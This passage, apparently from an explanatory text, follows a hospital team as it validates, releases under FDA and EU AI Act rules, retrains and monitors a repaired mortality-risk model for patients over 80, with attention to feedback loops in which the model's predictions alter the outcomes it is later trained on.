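The fair test of the repaired model uses the other half of the 200 patients from last year. With 100 patients and a death rate of 24%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out 12% but too large to tell 24% from 20%. Testing on a random sample of past patients held back from training would make the repair look like a bad mistake, because the new model predicts 24% for patients over 80, but most of those in the sample went to intensive care under the rule, and 12% of them died.

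The team next looks at patients whom the old model got wrong, such as those who died on a ward after a low risk estimate. It also needs to check patients whom the old model got right, because a new model can improve on average while making new mistakes that its users have no reason to expect. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) addresses this problem for models that rank patients by risk. The team can measure it by taking pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived, that the old model ranked correctly, and counting how many the new model also ranks correctly. If the new model ranks 960 of 1,000 such pairs correctly, the other 40 are unfamiliar errors for doctors who have learned when to rely on the old one.

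Subgroups need separate figures, as the edit to the pneumonia model showed. Here the groups to check include women, care-home residents, patients just under 80 and the very sick younger patients. Estimates for small groups will be imprecise. With 25 care-home residents, an estimate of 24% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

A second hospital is especially useful for this complaint if it never had the rule. Testing the new model on that hospital's patients over 80 will show whether it has learned about age or has only replaced one local habit with another. Models vary a lot in how well they transfer between hospitals. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* reports an AUC for sepsis between 0.869 and 0.885 in live use at three hospitals, while the lung cancer model described earlier did little better than guessing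 at a hospital outside its training data. Even a good AUC would not have exposed the original fault, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and patients over 80 may be too few to change the ranking much.

### A silent run

The new model then runs on current patients for some months without anyone seeing its output. Live data differ from a research file in important ways. Blood results may arrive late, a laboratory may change its units, or a field that was complete in the old records may still be empty when the doctor needs an estimate. Frameworks such as *DEPLOYR* (2023) can run a hospital's own models in real time inside the electronic medical record.

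In this case, the silent run can't confirm the 24% because the restored rule again sends patients over 80 to intensive care, so hardly any of them are on ordinary wards. The run can show that the inputs arrive correctly and that the estimates for younger ward patients are accurate. For patients over 80, the evidence is still the 100 test patients and the second hospital.

### Release and the rules on changing a model

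If the hospital bought the model, the manufacturer has to make the change, and the regulator may have to approve it. In the United States, a manufacturer can have a predetermined change control plan authorised with the device. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). An earlier version recommended that a plan contain the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

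According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one, though some other changes still require an application. The plan is optional, and a manufacturer without one has to handle each change under the ordinary rules.

A plan for yearly retraining on new patients would be easy to write, but it probably would not cover the repair in this example, because the repair changes what the output means. An objection that reveals a serious fault is likely to need a change that nobody foresaw, so the plan will help most with routine updates.

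Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and they must take suitable measures against any feedback loop that arises. A model retrained once a year might not count as one that "continues to learn", although feedback loops can affect it too.

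The rule does not apply to medical devices yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, the new date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. For the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, the date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. That list includes emergency patient triage, so the rule might apply earlier to a model that helps decide where emergency patients go.

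These duties could still change. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that medical technologies remain subject to both the AI Act and the device regulations. But Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 proposal by the European Commission to make the device rules the main framework.

On release, the hospital tells the doctor who complained what the team found. Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies of human teams in which people trusted decisions less when their leaders ignored their input. All the other doctors also need to know that "24%" now means the risk on an ordinary ward, because a doctor who reads it as the risk in intensive care will badly misjudge the patient's risk.

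### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

Retraining the repaired model can undo the repair. Suppose 1,000 patients like the 84-year-old arrive in the year after release. Their estimated risk of death is high, so doctors send 900 to intensive care, where 12% die, and keep 100 on ordinary wards, where 24% die. In total, 132 die, or about 13%. If an engineer who doesn't know the history retrains the model on all patients' outcomes, the estimate for such a patient falls from 24% to 13%, the age score falls to about +0.02, and the doctor's complaint is valid again. Retraining only on ward patients avoids this, but leaves 100 patients over 80, whom doctors probably kept on the wards because they looked strong.

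Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of such effects in a 2023 simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). If those are relative losses from an original specificity of 80%, false alarms would have risen from 200 per 1,000 survivors to between about 270 and 510.

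One model can also spoil the data for another. In one study, a new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury. When both models started at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The title of HealthDay's report, *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023), states the study's conclusion.

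A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) consider a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death, so the patient receives palliative care instead of treatment and dies. The next version of the model learns from that death as if the prediction had been right. The researchers simulated this with the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. They changed a survivor's record to a death whenever the model predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted the prediction.

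The false-alarm rate started at 20%. It rose to 45.6% after 30 new patients for a model first trained on 100 patients, but was still 19.2% after 20 new patients for a model first trained on 1,000, because correct records greatly outnumbered the altered ones. Both rates were measured when a statistical test first detected the loop, so the second doesn't show that a model trained on more patients is safe for years. In a longer simulation with 50 updates, the false-alarm rate kept rising while the AUC hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

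This is a worst case, as Adam and colleagues say, because few false alarms in practice lead to a death. The rise was slower when simulated clinicians trusted the model only part of the time, which is another reason for doctors to form their own opinion first.

In the simulations, updating on only the newest patients was among the worst methods, and keeping the original training data slowed the rise. The best remedy Adam and colleagues tried was to leave out every new patient the model had flagged. Never updating the model worked better than updating it with outcomes it had altered, but much worse than updating it with unaltered ones. A hospital therefore needs to know which outcomes its model has affected. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the people affected by predictions. For the 84-year-old, that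 means recording the doctor's first judgement, the estimate she saw, and where the patient went.

### Monitoring and reversal

Each month after release, the team compares predicted and actual deaths among patients on ordinary wards, with separate figures for those over 80. It also tracks false alarms, which the AUC does not always reflect. Complaints are a useful signal but a poor measure of success, because fewer of them could mean that the model has improved, that doctors have got used to it, or that they have given up reporting.

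The team should decide before release what would make them withdraw the model, because afterwards everyone involved will have reasons to wait for more data. Some hospitals have had to act quickly, including one mentioned in ACP Internist that temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts when the first wave of COVID-19 changed their pattern.

If the repaired model turns out to be faulty, the safe fallback is the arrangement used during the repair, with no recommendation for patients over 80 and the old rule in force. Restoring the previous version, as software teams usually do after a bad release, would bring back the 12% estimate and send these patients to ordinary wards again. Staff have to be able to switch to the fallback at night without waiting for an engineer.
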